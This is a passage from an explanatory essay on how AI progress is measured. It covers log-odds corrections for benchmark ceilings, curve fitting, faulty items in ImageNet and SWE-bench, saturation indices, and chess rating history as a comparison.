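Setting the ceiling too low has the opposite effect, making steady growth appear to accelerate. If the true ceiling is 100% and the analyst assumes 96%, steady yearly gains of 1 appear as 1.08, 1.25 and 2.45, and the fourth year's score of 98% is above the assumed ceiling.

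Fitting an S-curve to benchmark scores and reading off the level where it flattens can give the wrong ceiling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted several kinds of curve to the best scores on five benchmarks. For MMLU, the best fit to seven data points was an S-curve that levels off at 94%, but it beat a straight line only narrowly. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best fit to eight points was an S-curve that levels off at 92%. The curve for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

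The top GPQA score also rose, reaching 94% by March 2026, according to *The Shape of the Thing*, a post by Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI.

A barrier in ability at 94% and a ceiling on the score of 94% produce the same flattening, so even a good fit cannot distinguish them. An analyst who estimates the ceiling from the curve has assumed that the flattening comes from the test rather than from ability, and the corrected log-odds will then show little or no bend. The ceiling has to be estimated independently of the curve, usually by experts who check each question and its answer.

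### How much the test can bear

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared slopes on four measures of AI ability, each on a scale meant to have no upper limit. It tested whether one straight line or some other curve best predicted later results. For WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, it applied the same correction for guessing and ceilings as in step 2, and one straight line did best. On the other three measures progress had sped up, and two lines did best, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as earlier models.

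The researchers were looking for a change around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, not at a human baseline. Six of their eight candidate curves could only be straight or bend upwards, so the analysis was better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. They also warn that the three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

Searching the data for the date of a break makes false alarms common. Ho and colleagues generated artificial scores with no change in the rate of progress, then ran a procedure that looked for a doubling of that rate. The procedure reported a doubling 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Fixing the break at the date when AI scores cross the human level avoids this search.

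Sampling error in log-odds also grows near the top of a benchmark's range. On a benchmark of 200 questions, it is about 0.3 units either way at a score of 50%. At 98% it is about one unit, as much as a year's progress in the example, because the model misses only about four questions. When models pass human performance at a high score, most of the later data comes from this noisy region. Epoch AI also points out that models improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle of a benchmark's range.

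The hardest problem is that the sigmoid is itself an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, in which the score rises in proportion to ability until it reaches 100%. It fitted their data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against the sigmoid's 86.4%. If a score rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95%, the clipped line implies that ability gained 23, 15 and then 7 units, which is a real slowdown, while the sigmoid implies steady progress.

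*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on measuring AI ability, agrees that scores flattening near 100% do not prove that AI progress has stalled. But it argues that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability only because the analyst chose the logistic curve. Chess rating systems once used a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for players' performance, and switched to the logistic curve because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal distribution predicted. AI benchmark scores at the extremes are too noisy to choose between curves in this way.

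Converting the steady example with the normal curve instead gives yearly gains of 0.62, 0.56, 0.49 and 0.43, a slowdown of about 30% in four years. The essay's author considers the choice of curve a minor issue for the broad trend across many models, but it has a large effect when comparing slopes just before and just after a line at 90%. A modest bend in log-odds is therefore weak evidence of a barrier. A slope that falls nearly to zero on a benchmark with a well-checked ceiling would be hard to explain with any reasonable choice of curve.

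### Why early scores do not reveal the top

Predicting a barrier from the early part of a curve would be useful, but Owen (2024) pointed out that language-model performance is especially hard to forecast before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its sigmoid. Ho and colleagues draw on Owen's work on predicting benchmark scores.

Under the formula, early scores can be nearly identical on a benchmark with a ceiling of 100% and one that levels off at 50%. With a suitable difference in difficulty, a system gaining one unit of ability a year would score 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7% in three successive years on the first benchmark, and 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.5% on the second. These scores are too close to distinguish with any realistic amount of data. Three years later they would be 50% and 33%, and after two more years 88% and 47%.

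Ho and colleagues had a related problem with the newest benchmarks in their collection. Almost all systems still score near the bottom of these, which the researchers think makes their method overestimate how hard the benchmarks are. An S-curve fitted before the halfway point is very weak evidence of where scores will level off, so such data give almost no support to a forecast that scores will stop at the human level or easily pass it.

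### Marcus and the flattening of 2024

People drew conclusions about AI from flattening scores well before these methods appeared. *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, plotted the MMLU scores of OpenAI's successive language models in April 2024. Scores jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but barely moved in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the then-latest GPT-4 Turbo. Marcus read this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

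Marcus acknowledged that a percentage score cannot go from 85 to 115, and he guessed that the practical ceiling on MMLU might be 95%. His "gut sense" was that models had not reached that ceiling yet.

Marcus's figures can be used to estimate how much the score would have risen at a steady rate of improvement. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. If GPT-4 scored about 85% and the ceiling is 95%, then after correcting for guessing, the log-odds rose by 2.8 units in a little under three years, or about one unit a year. Another thirteen months at that rate would have taken the score to about 91%, or to about 89% if the calculation uses a ceiling of 90%. The score would therefore have risen only four to six points even at a steady rate. Marcus saw a smaller gain, so he was probably right that progress in this period was slow for reasons beyond the flattening of the percentage scale.

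Marcus also found a test with more room at the top, based on the Connections puzzle in *The New York Times*, where players sort words into hidden groups. He estimated that bright people get 90% or more. The benchmark's author, Lech Mazur, reported scores of 4.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 31.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 31%, a score should be climbing at 86% of its peak speed, so flattening there would be a much better sign of slower progress. Marcus again found a big leap to GPT-4 and only a modest gain from there to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

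This was sound practice, and better than most arguments about plateaus. But both charts end with about a year of updates to a single model, which is too short a period to distinguish the end of a trend from a pause between large releases. His third piece of evidence was that half a dozen rival models had converged on GPT-4's level, but that would look the same whether or not the frontier was about to move again.

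Whether AI shows diminishing returns also depends on what the phrase means. Gwern points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scale in AI have always diminished, because each further improvement takes a larger multiple of the computation and data used for training. Gwern thinks the phrase should mean doing worse than predicted by the known scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the resources spent on it. Marcus's charts have time on the horizontal axis and don't show resources, so they cannot show diminishing returns in that sense.

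Ho and colleagues fit a trend across many benchmarks and found that it most likely broke in April 2024, the month of Marcus's post, with progress almost twice as fast afterward. Their false-alarm figures are a reason for caution about the exact date. In a later post, *CONFIRMED*, Marcus still stood by what he had written in April. The slow year he noticed was probably real, but it was a poor predictor of the years that followed.

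### Can an S-shaped chart show exponential progress?

In 2026 the debate shifted to whether rising percentage scores show that AI is improving exponentially. Mollick's March post presented charts of four benchmarks: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by academics), a set of pencil puzzles, and GDPval, where judges compare AI work with that of experienced professionals. He said they showed the same exponential curve, with "few signs of slowdown, at least until they reach the top possible score".

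*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply published the same month, objects that all four scores are percentages, while an exponential curve eventually passes 100%. The curve Mollick fitted to GDPval would have passed it around 21 April 2026, implying that AI would then beat professionals more than 100% of the time, which is impossible. His GPQA curve was above the scores of the latest eight models. The reply argues that an S-curve fits better and that the charts are therefore evidence against continuing exponential improvement.

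The objection to the fitted curves is correct, and Mollick had conceded in a social-media post that "technically" he meant logistic (S-shaped) improvement. But the conclusion about AI does not follow, because any sustained growth in ability has to produce an S-shaped curve in a percentage score. Suppose that ability grows exponentially, rising by 0.5 log-odds in the first year, with the gain doubling every year after that. A score that starts at 50% then rises to 62%, 82%, 97% and 99.9%, flattening as it nears 100%.

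Progress on GDPval can look slower or faster depending on the scale. The reply treats the last step, from about 71% to 83%, as a sign of slowing because, at 12 points, it was the smallest gain between successive models. But the odds doubled within about three months, from 2.4 wins or ties for every loss to 4.9. The human level on GDPval is also unusually low. A system that performed exactly as well as the professionals would score about 50%, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour. The score should climb fastest near that level and flatten well above it.

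This still does not establish that the four charts show exponential progress. Each one-unit rise in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so if log-odds rise in a straight line, the same data can be described as exponential growth in the odds or linear growth in ability. The essay on y-axes argues that AI ability has no natural unit that would make one description the right one. In June 2026, Mollick wrote in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* that GDPval and two measures based on the length of tasks were all rising at a "better than exponential rate". A percentage score can do that only for a while, because it cannot exceed 100%.

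Both sides also had very few data points, with five scores in the GDPval curve and seven in the pencil-puzzle chart. The reply's author notes that the leading system on the puzzles cost $8.08 per attempt and the weakest $0.0015, and suspects that higher scores come largely from higher spending. Converting to log-odds does not correct for this. A rising frontier score reflects both better models and bigger budgets, and a flat one may only mean that nobody wanted to pay more.

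In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander responds to the broader argument that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. He agrees, but objects that this can't be used to predict when growth will slow. Year after year, official forecasters expected solar power to level off, but installations kept growing at the same rate. His main example from AI is a sigmoid that Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), fitted to the length of tasks that AI can do. Its turning point was in June 2025, although they said the data could not rule out either an exponential or a sigmoid.

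When Alexander has no good model of what drives a trend, he assumes by default that it will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019 and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. That estimate depends heavily on the starting date and on a formula that he admits he cannot justify for AI. His argument also applies only to measures without a maximum. A percentage score has a maximum, and its formula already puts the start of the slowing halfway between the guessing score and the ceiling.

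## What the last wrong answers are: faulty questions or hard ones

When the frontier score on a benchmark levels off at 90%, researchers can read the questions AI systems still get wrong to see why. Some questions have a wrong answer in the key or leave out something the solver needs, which lowers the benchmark's ceiling. Others are sound but much harder than the rest, so they slow progress toward 100% without lowering the ceiling.

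A curve can also go flat because people stop submitting results. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and lists three causes of a long halt: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its ceiling. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so lost interest is probably common. Of the 1,079 progress curves the paper sorts by shape, 460 grew steadily, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

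Faulty questions make up a growing share of wrong answers as systems improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer key and every system fails them. A system that scores 60% gets 40 questions in 100 wrong, and 5 of those, or one in eight, are faulty. At a score of 90%, faulty questions account for half of the errors, and at 94%, five in six.

Most wrong answers from systems that are still far from the top therefore reflect the systems' own limitations rather than faulty questions. In building *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean test of language models, researchers sorted 5,808 wrong responses to questions from three existing benchmarks. They traced 342 (6%) to defective questions and nearly 90% to missing knowledge or a failure to apply it.

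### ImageNet's labels

In the usual test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, systems assign each of 50,000 images to one of 1,000 classes. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), a summary of that year's AI Index, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

At about that time, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models. They used a version of the test that accepts several labels per image, on which the best models scored just over 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, so the models still made obvious mistakes on roughly 1% of the images. They collected 68 of the worst cases into a small test on which a good system should be nearly perfect, but the models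 of 2022 fell far short.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from AI models, drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images show objects from several classes, although the original test accepts only one class per image.

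A system that always named something in the picture could therefore match the original label on at most 88% of the images. The top score reached 91% in 2021, so the best systems must have been getting credit for wrong answers.

EVA-02 was the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested. On the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, it matched the old label 91.3% of the time and a new label 91.4% of the time, but the two scores come partly from different images. Where the old label was correct, EVA-02 was right about 97% of the time. On the 4,150 images where the old label was wrong, it gave a correct answer about a third of the time. To reach its old score, it must also have repeated the old mistake on at least another third. Presumably the training images contain similar mistakes, and the model learned them.

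General-purpose models had less chance to learn these habits. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 72.5% on the old labels and 77.6% on the new ones, so most of its errors remained. Even on images that show a single class and were correctly labeled to begin with, it scored only 80.9%.

The 12% is uncertain. The annotators were not experts on wildlife, which makes up many of the classes, and the AI suggestions may have influenced them. An earlier relabelling by other researchers puts the share of wrong labels at 15.7%, and the two efforts agree on only 86% of images about whether the label is right.

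*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the new labels to examine 1,892 images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all got wrong. Of those whose new label was clear, 61% had a wrong original label, against 11.1% of the whole test. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11%, about 200 images, had a correct label and showed one object. About a fifth of all mislabelled images were among the 1,892, compared with fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones.

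Images with sound labels that all of these classifiers get wrong make up about 0.4% of the test. Any single classifier misses more than that (EVA-02 misses 3% of the images with sound labels), but a later model could plausibly fix the additional errors.

The ceiling applies to people too, because someone who carefully names what is in each picture will disagree with the 12% of labels that are wrong. The best-known human score on ImageNet allows five guesses per image, so it cannot be compared directly with these one-guess percentages. But on any benchmark with many faulty questions, strong human experts and strong AI systems should both score just below the same ceiling. Their scores will then be close even if human ability does not limit the systems.

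When the answer key records what most people say, a system can also pass the human score by agreeing with the majority more reliably than one person does. That may partly explain the results on a test of questions about images, where Stanford HAI reports a top score of 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%.

### Wrong keys and broken tests in text benchmarks

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) applied the same approach to MMLU. It collected the questions that two models both missed, had a GPT model answer them independently, and compared that model's answers with the official key. This is an easy way to find suspicious questions, but it is a weak measure of the share that are faulty, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes.

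If answer-key errors were the only thing stopping systems at the expert estimate of 89.8% on MMLU, about one in ten of the benchmark's listed answers would have to be wrong. About one in seventeen would have to be wrong for such errors alone to explain the 94% limit that Krakauer fitted to the scores.

Expert-written questions can be worse, and what makes them hard to answer also makes them hard to check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. That implies a ceiling of about 84% for such questions, give or take seven points because the sample is small.

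A poor grading program can mark a correct answer wrong even when the question and answer key are sound. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded physics answers and attributed each apparent mistake to the model, the grader or the benchmark. Grader errors came mainly from rule-based programs that did not recognise correct answers written in an equivalent mathematical form. The researchers concluded that the leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

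The most detailed audits concern coding. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A system is given the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that were missing from the description, such as a specific function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other seven had assorted problems.

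If no system could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the frontier score of 80.9%. But OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The model had seen the projects' code in training, and in one case its reasoning referred to the release notes of the software it was fixing. The leading system's score could therefore mean that it solved 97% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, or 89% of the sound tasks and 31 of the flawed ones.

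Earlier estimates were that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty, which would put the maximum score at 90% to 95%. OpenAI's figure is not a full count either, because the company did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

People wrote an accepted fix for every SWE-bench task, but this doesn't show that humans would score 100%, because the tests were written to go with those fixes. An engineer who saw only the bug report would fail many of the flawed tasks, just as a model does.

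OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The frontier score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1% broken.

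| Benchmark | Share found faulty | Ceiling if nobody could pass the faulty items | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original labels | about 12% (Volkov and colleagues) | 88% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% (OpenAI) | 84% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27% to 34% (OpenAI) | 66% to 73% | 80% |

On two of the three benchmarks, the frontier score is above the supposed ceiling. On SWE-Bench Pro, this is partly because some tests are too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. Leaving those tasks out of the count raises the ceiling to about 75% to 77%, which is still below the frontier score. Systems must therefore be passing some broken tasks by guessing what the hidden tests require or by remembering the original code.

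This complicates the ceiling correction used in the test for a bend. Taking 70% as the ceiling for SWE-Bench Pro gives a corrected score above 100%, which has no log-odds, while taking 100% produces a false bend as the systems run out of sound tasks. Removing the faulty tasks and rescoring every system on the rest avoids both problems, but few benchmark-makers have done it.

The tests that replace old benchmarks also contain faulty questions. To make a harder test, researchers often keep only the questions that current models fail, which selects for wrong labels as well as hard questions. Guo found that each time this filtering halves the number of images, the share of wrong labels among the remaining images grows by a factor of about 1.4. ImageNet-Hard was made this way, and 32% of the images it takes from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

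People can prevent this by checking the questions left after filtering. For ImageNet-A, annotators picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filter had run. An annotator for Guo's study judged about 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Correcting the labels doesn't always remove the failures, either. When Guo rescored the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers, the best model's accuracy changed by only one point.

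### When a benchmark no longer separates the top systems

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when its scores cannot reliably distinguish the top models and those models are near the highest score anyone could expect. If the top models are merely bunched together, it calls the benchmark stagnant.

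They turn the bunching into an index. Let *s*₁ be the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best, and *n* the number of questions. Then

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores would vary by chance, and *R* is the size of the actual gap relative to SE. If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the SE, the index is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

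By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them at 0.9 or above. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years. This age trend was modest and not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers considered many properties together, age and size were the two most consistent predictors, with larger tests less saturated.

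The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index adjusts for *n*, the number of questions in a benchmark. The standard method in sampling theory is to divide by *n*, but the researchers divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 94% and the fifth 92%, their formula gives an index of 0.91, which is very high saturation, while dividing by 1,000 gives 0.05, which is low. When the researchers checked the effect of switching to *n*, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although their order barely changed. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the count above any threshold.

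The index also covers only half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading models are automatically near it, even when that score is low. Some of the 29 may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated, and a better model could still beat the current best score.

They deliberately leave human scores out. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models that have reached the human level may still be easy to tell apart. For example, a benchmark with a human baseline of 60% still ranks five systems well if they score between 70% and 90%. The top systems can also tie below the human score. A tie near a human baseline is therefore no evidence that the baseline caused it.

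In their data, benchmarks with documented quality problems were more often saturated, but these were also 21 months older on average, so the analysis cannot show that the faults were responsible. Expert-made benchmarks saturated less than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

### Easy questions that systems miss some of the time

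Some of the last wrong answers come from sound questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The researchers tested 18 models from leading developers. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When they had four tries and any success counted, they solved every group, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

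Some drop is expected because a system that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People make slips too, so a human baseline under the same strict rule would also be below 100%.

The stricter rule lowers the score from 97% to 85.8%, or from 3.5 to 1.8 in log-odds, which leaves more room to measure improvement. Near 97%, a few questions either way change the log-odds a great deal. A developer could make a model much more reliable and barely raise its single-try score, so part of the apparent plateau near 100% may be progress that the usual scoring rule cannot measure.

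Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. However, the test overrepresents easy tasks that models were known to struggle with, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

### How the spread of difficulty shapes a curve

The S-shaped formula for percentage scores gives a whole benchmark a single difficulty. In reality each question has its own, and the expected score is an average over them:

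$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(\theta - b_i)$$

Here *θ* is the system's latent ability, *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of question *i*, and σ is the same sigmoid as before. If the difficulties are bunched, the curve can flatten well below the ceiling, even if ability rises steadily and every question is sound.

For example, suppose that 80 questions in 100 have difficulty 0 and the other 20 have difficulty 8, and that a system starts at ability 0 and gains one unit a year. From the second year on, its yearly scores are about 70%, 76%, 79%, 80%, 82%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Progress nearly stops at around 80% because the system already answers almost all the easy questions but still few of the hard ones. If experts happened to score 80%, the chart would appear to show a stall at the human level that lasted about three years. This may explain some of the 241 curves that Ott and colleagues saw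 go flat and then jump, though a technical breakthrough would produce the same pattern.

Real benchmarks have such gaps. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks from the successes and failures of many models, then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In eight of the 25, at least a tenth of the range had no questions in it. The 2024 AIME mathematics contest, with 30 questions, had a gap covering 18% of the range, and its five largest gaps together covered half. Larger benchmarks can have large gaps too. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, had one covering 16.5% of its range.

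Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only on questions within one band of difficulty, and that band is narrower than the benchmark's widest gap, its score may not change, however many times the test is run. This is a worst case, but a model that improves at every difficulty will still gain a little on the questions at either edge of the gap, as in the example above, so the gap slows the rise in its score without stopping it.

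As systems improve, changes in their scores depend on fewer questions. A system that scores 95% on a 500-question test has only 25 more to get right. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that the remaining information in an ageing benchmark is concentrated in its hard tail, the small share of questions close to the limit of what the best systems can do. They also argue that replacements get more expensive, because only a few experts can write and check questions at that level. Their model assumes that questions are most informative when their difficulty matches the best systems' ability, so the concentration in the hard tail follows almost directly from that assumption. Their evidence on the cost of experts comes from micro1, a platform that has signed up such experts.

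### Comparing the two halves of a curve

For tasks that people can time, a natural measure of difficulty is how long a skilled person needs. Task lengths in a benchmark often seem to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from one hour to four is the same as from four hours to sixteen.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a system completes every task shorter than some length and fails every longer one, and that this length doubles at regular intervals. The length then moves along the logarithmic scale at a constant speed, and the system's score is the share of tasks below that length. Plotted over time, the score follows the running total of the bell curve.

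Take a benchmark whose typical task lasts one hour and where one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of four. If the length a system can handle doubles every six months, the scores are:

| Time | Longest task completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One year before the midpoint | 15 minutes | 16% |
| Midpoint | 1 hour | 50% |
| One year after | 4 hours | 84% |
| Two years after | 16 hours | 98% |

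A bell curve is symmetrical, so steady progress takes as long to go from 16% to 50% as from 50% to 84%. An analyst can therefore test for a real slowdown by fitting the curve to the first half of the scores, predicting the second half, and checking whether the actual scores arrive late. In the example, if the frontier score took 18 months to go from 50% to 84% instead of the predicted 12, the length of task that systems could handle would seem to have grown at only two-thirds of its earlier rate.

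The test assumes that the benchmark's task lengths are spread symmetrically. If there are more very long tasks than in a bell curve, higher scores will come later than expected even when progress is steady.

Faulty tasks have the same effect. If 10% of the tasks in the example are impossible and the analyst doesn't know it, scores take about 13 months to rise from 16% to 50% and about 16 months to rise from 50% to 84%. Progress appears to slow by more than a fifth. The two figures would be the same if that 10% were sound tasks that each took a person several years. The analyst can't tell from the scores which case applies, and so has to read the tasks, or have people time them, before fitting a curve.

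The person who proposed the test fitted curves like this to four leaderboards, and all of them levelled off below 80%. It seemed very unlikely that more than 20% of the questions were faulty, so the flattening looked like slower progress. OpenAI's estimates that 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty make that inference less safe.

Even without faulty tasks, a single benchmark gives only weak evidence about whether progress is slowing. Frontier scores jump when companies release new models, so a release that comes three months late can look like a slowdown. Pooling several benchmarks would help if their faults were removed first. Because the midpoint has no connection with human performance, a slowdown after it would suggest a barrier at the human level only if the slowdown began when scores crossed a human baseline.

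### What new benchmarks do to an average

Many charts combine benchmarks by averaging their scores, so the result depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose an index averages three tests, with scores of 90%, 90% and, for SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%. The average is 87%. The index-makers decide that SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful and replace it with SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best system scores 23.3%. The average immediately falls to 68%, although no system has got worse. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro has reached 80.3%, and the average is back at 87%. A reader who compares only the first and last points on the chart would conclude that systems had not improved.

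Keeping the solved benchmarks causes a different distortion. If six out of ten benchmarks are at their ceilings and systems gain 20 points on each of the other four, the average rises by only 8 points. Dropping the solved ones would make the same progress appear as a 20-point rise. The more benchmarks are solved, the larger this gap becomes. The AI Index team made a similar choice for 2023, when it analysed more than 50 benchmarks and published a little over 20. According to Stanford HAI, it left some out because they showed so little progress.

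Replacing benchmarks also affects how the average compares with human performance. Benchmark-makers usually look for questions that people can answer and AI cannot, so AI scores on a new benchmark start below the human baseline. An average over only the newest benchmarks would stay below the human level for as long as people could find such questions, however much the systems improved.

Hard questions are getting more difficult to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the old benchmark format obsolete, meaning text-only questions that experts can solve within hours and that have easily graded answers. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, lasted unusually long but is now clearly saturated. The post suggests dropping at least one feature of that format, for example by adding images, setting much longer tasks, or having human judges assess work that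 a program cannot grade.

It also suggests tasks beyond what experts can do. FrontierMath: Open Problems contains mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. The human score is zero by design, so any success by an AI system exceeds it. PostTrainBench scores AI systems on how well they can train other models, and its human baseline is 51.1%. Epoch AI sees no reason to treat such a test as finished when a system matches that baseline.

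## Chess, Go and image recognition before and after the human level

Most progress curves end soon after they cross the human level, which is where the effect of any barrier there would start to show. Chess is the main exception. Testers have rated chess programs against one another since the 1980s, and for about half of that time the best program has been stronger than any person. Go and ImageNet have shorter records beyond the human level, but they still allow a rough comparison of the pace of progress before and after it.

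### A scale without a maximum

Elo ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. If the players' ratings are *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the first player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. This is the same sigmoid that turns ability into a benchmark score, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

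In chess and Go, testers can replace a beaten opponent with a stronger one, whereas a benchmark's difficulty stays fixed. However strong two programs are, if they are well matched, each scores about 50%, where the sigmoid relating strength to score is steepest. A rating therefore doesn't flatten merely because a score is approaching 100%.

The longest record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose ratings run from 1984 to 2023. The best program on its list was rated 2902 at the end of 2006, 3241 at the end of 2013 and 3573 at the end of 2020, so the top rating rose by 339 points in the first seven years and 332 in the next seven. The highest rating any person has held is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Against a player with a constant rating of 2882, the three programs would have expected scores of 53%, 89% and 98%. A chart of those percentages would show a gain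 of 36 percentage points followed by one of 9, so progress would appear to slow sharply just above the human level even though the ratings rose at nearly the same pace.

### Chess since 1984

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, puts the human range in chess at ratings from about 800 (a beginner) to 2882. According to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to cross that range, from around 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 passed the top. The best human rating at that point was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a published diagram that gives no source.

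IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, which many people would give as the year computers passed the human level at chess, but winning a six-game match does not establish a higher rating. Deep Blue was also a specially built machine. The best program on the Swedish list, which tested software on ordinary computers, was then rated 2418.

The list's year-end leaders give these rates of gain:

| Period | Rating at the start | Rating at the end | Points a year |
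|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1997 | 1631 | 2418 | 61 |
| 1997–2006 | 2418 | 2902 | 54 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 | 3573 | 48 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 | 3586 | 4 |

Until 2020, progress in chess programs slowed only gently, and the slowdown began before they reached the level of the best human players. If they reached that level in 2006, their ratings rose by 58 points a year before then and 48 points a year afterward, a fall of about a sixth. Using 1997 instead also gives a fall of about a sixth. That is a small slowdown if human performance is a barrier, and the record is uneven enough that it may not mean much.

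AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds only one notable departure, a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of ordinary progress. The rating association had introduced faster computers and a much better program, Rybka 3, at the same time. The top rating then rose only from 3238 at the end of 2008 to 3241 at the end of 2013. A chart drawn in 2013 would have shown a plateau starting two years after programs passed people, but that plateau was some 350 points above the best human rating, and ratings later rose again.

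Faster computers explain part of the uneven progress. For long stretches the list's leaders ran on one type of processor, so later programs could gain only from better software. With the processor held constant, the top rating rose 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, 16 a year from 2008 to 2016, and 56 a year from 2017 to 2020, more than a decade after programs passed the human level.

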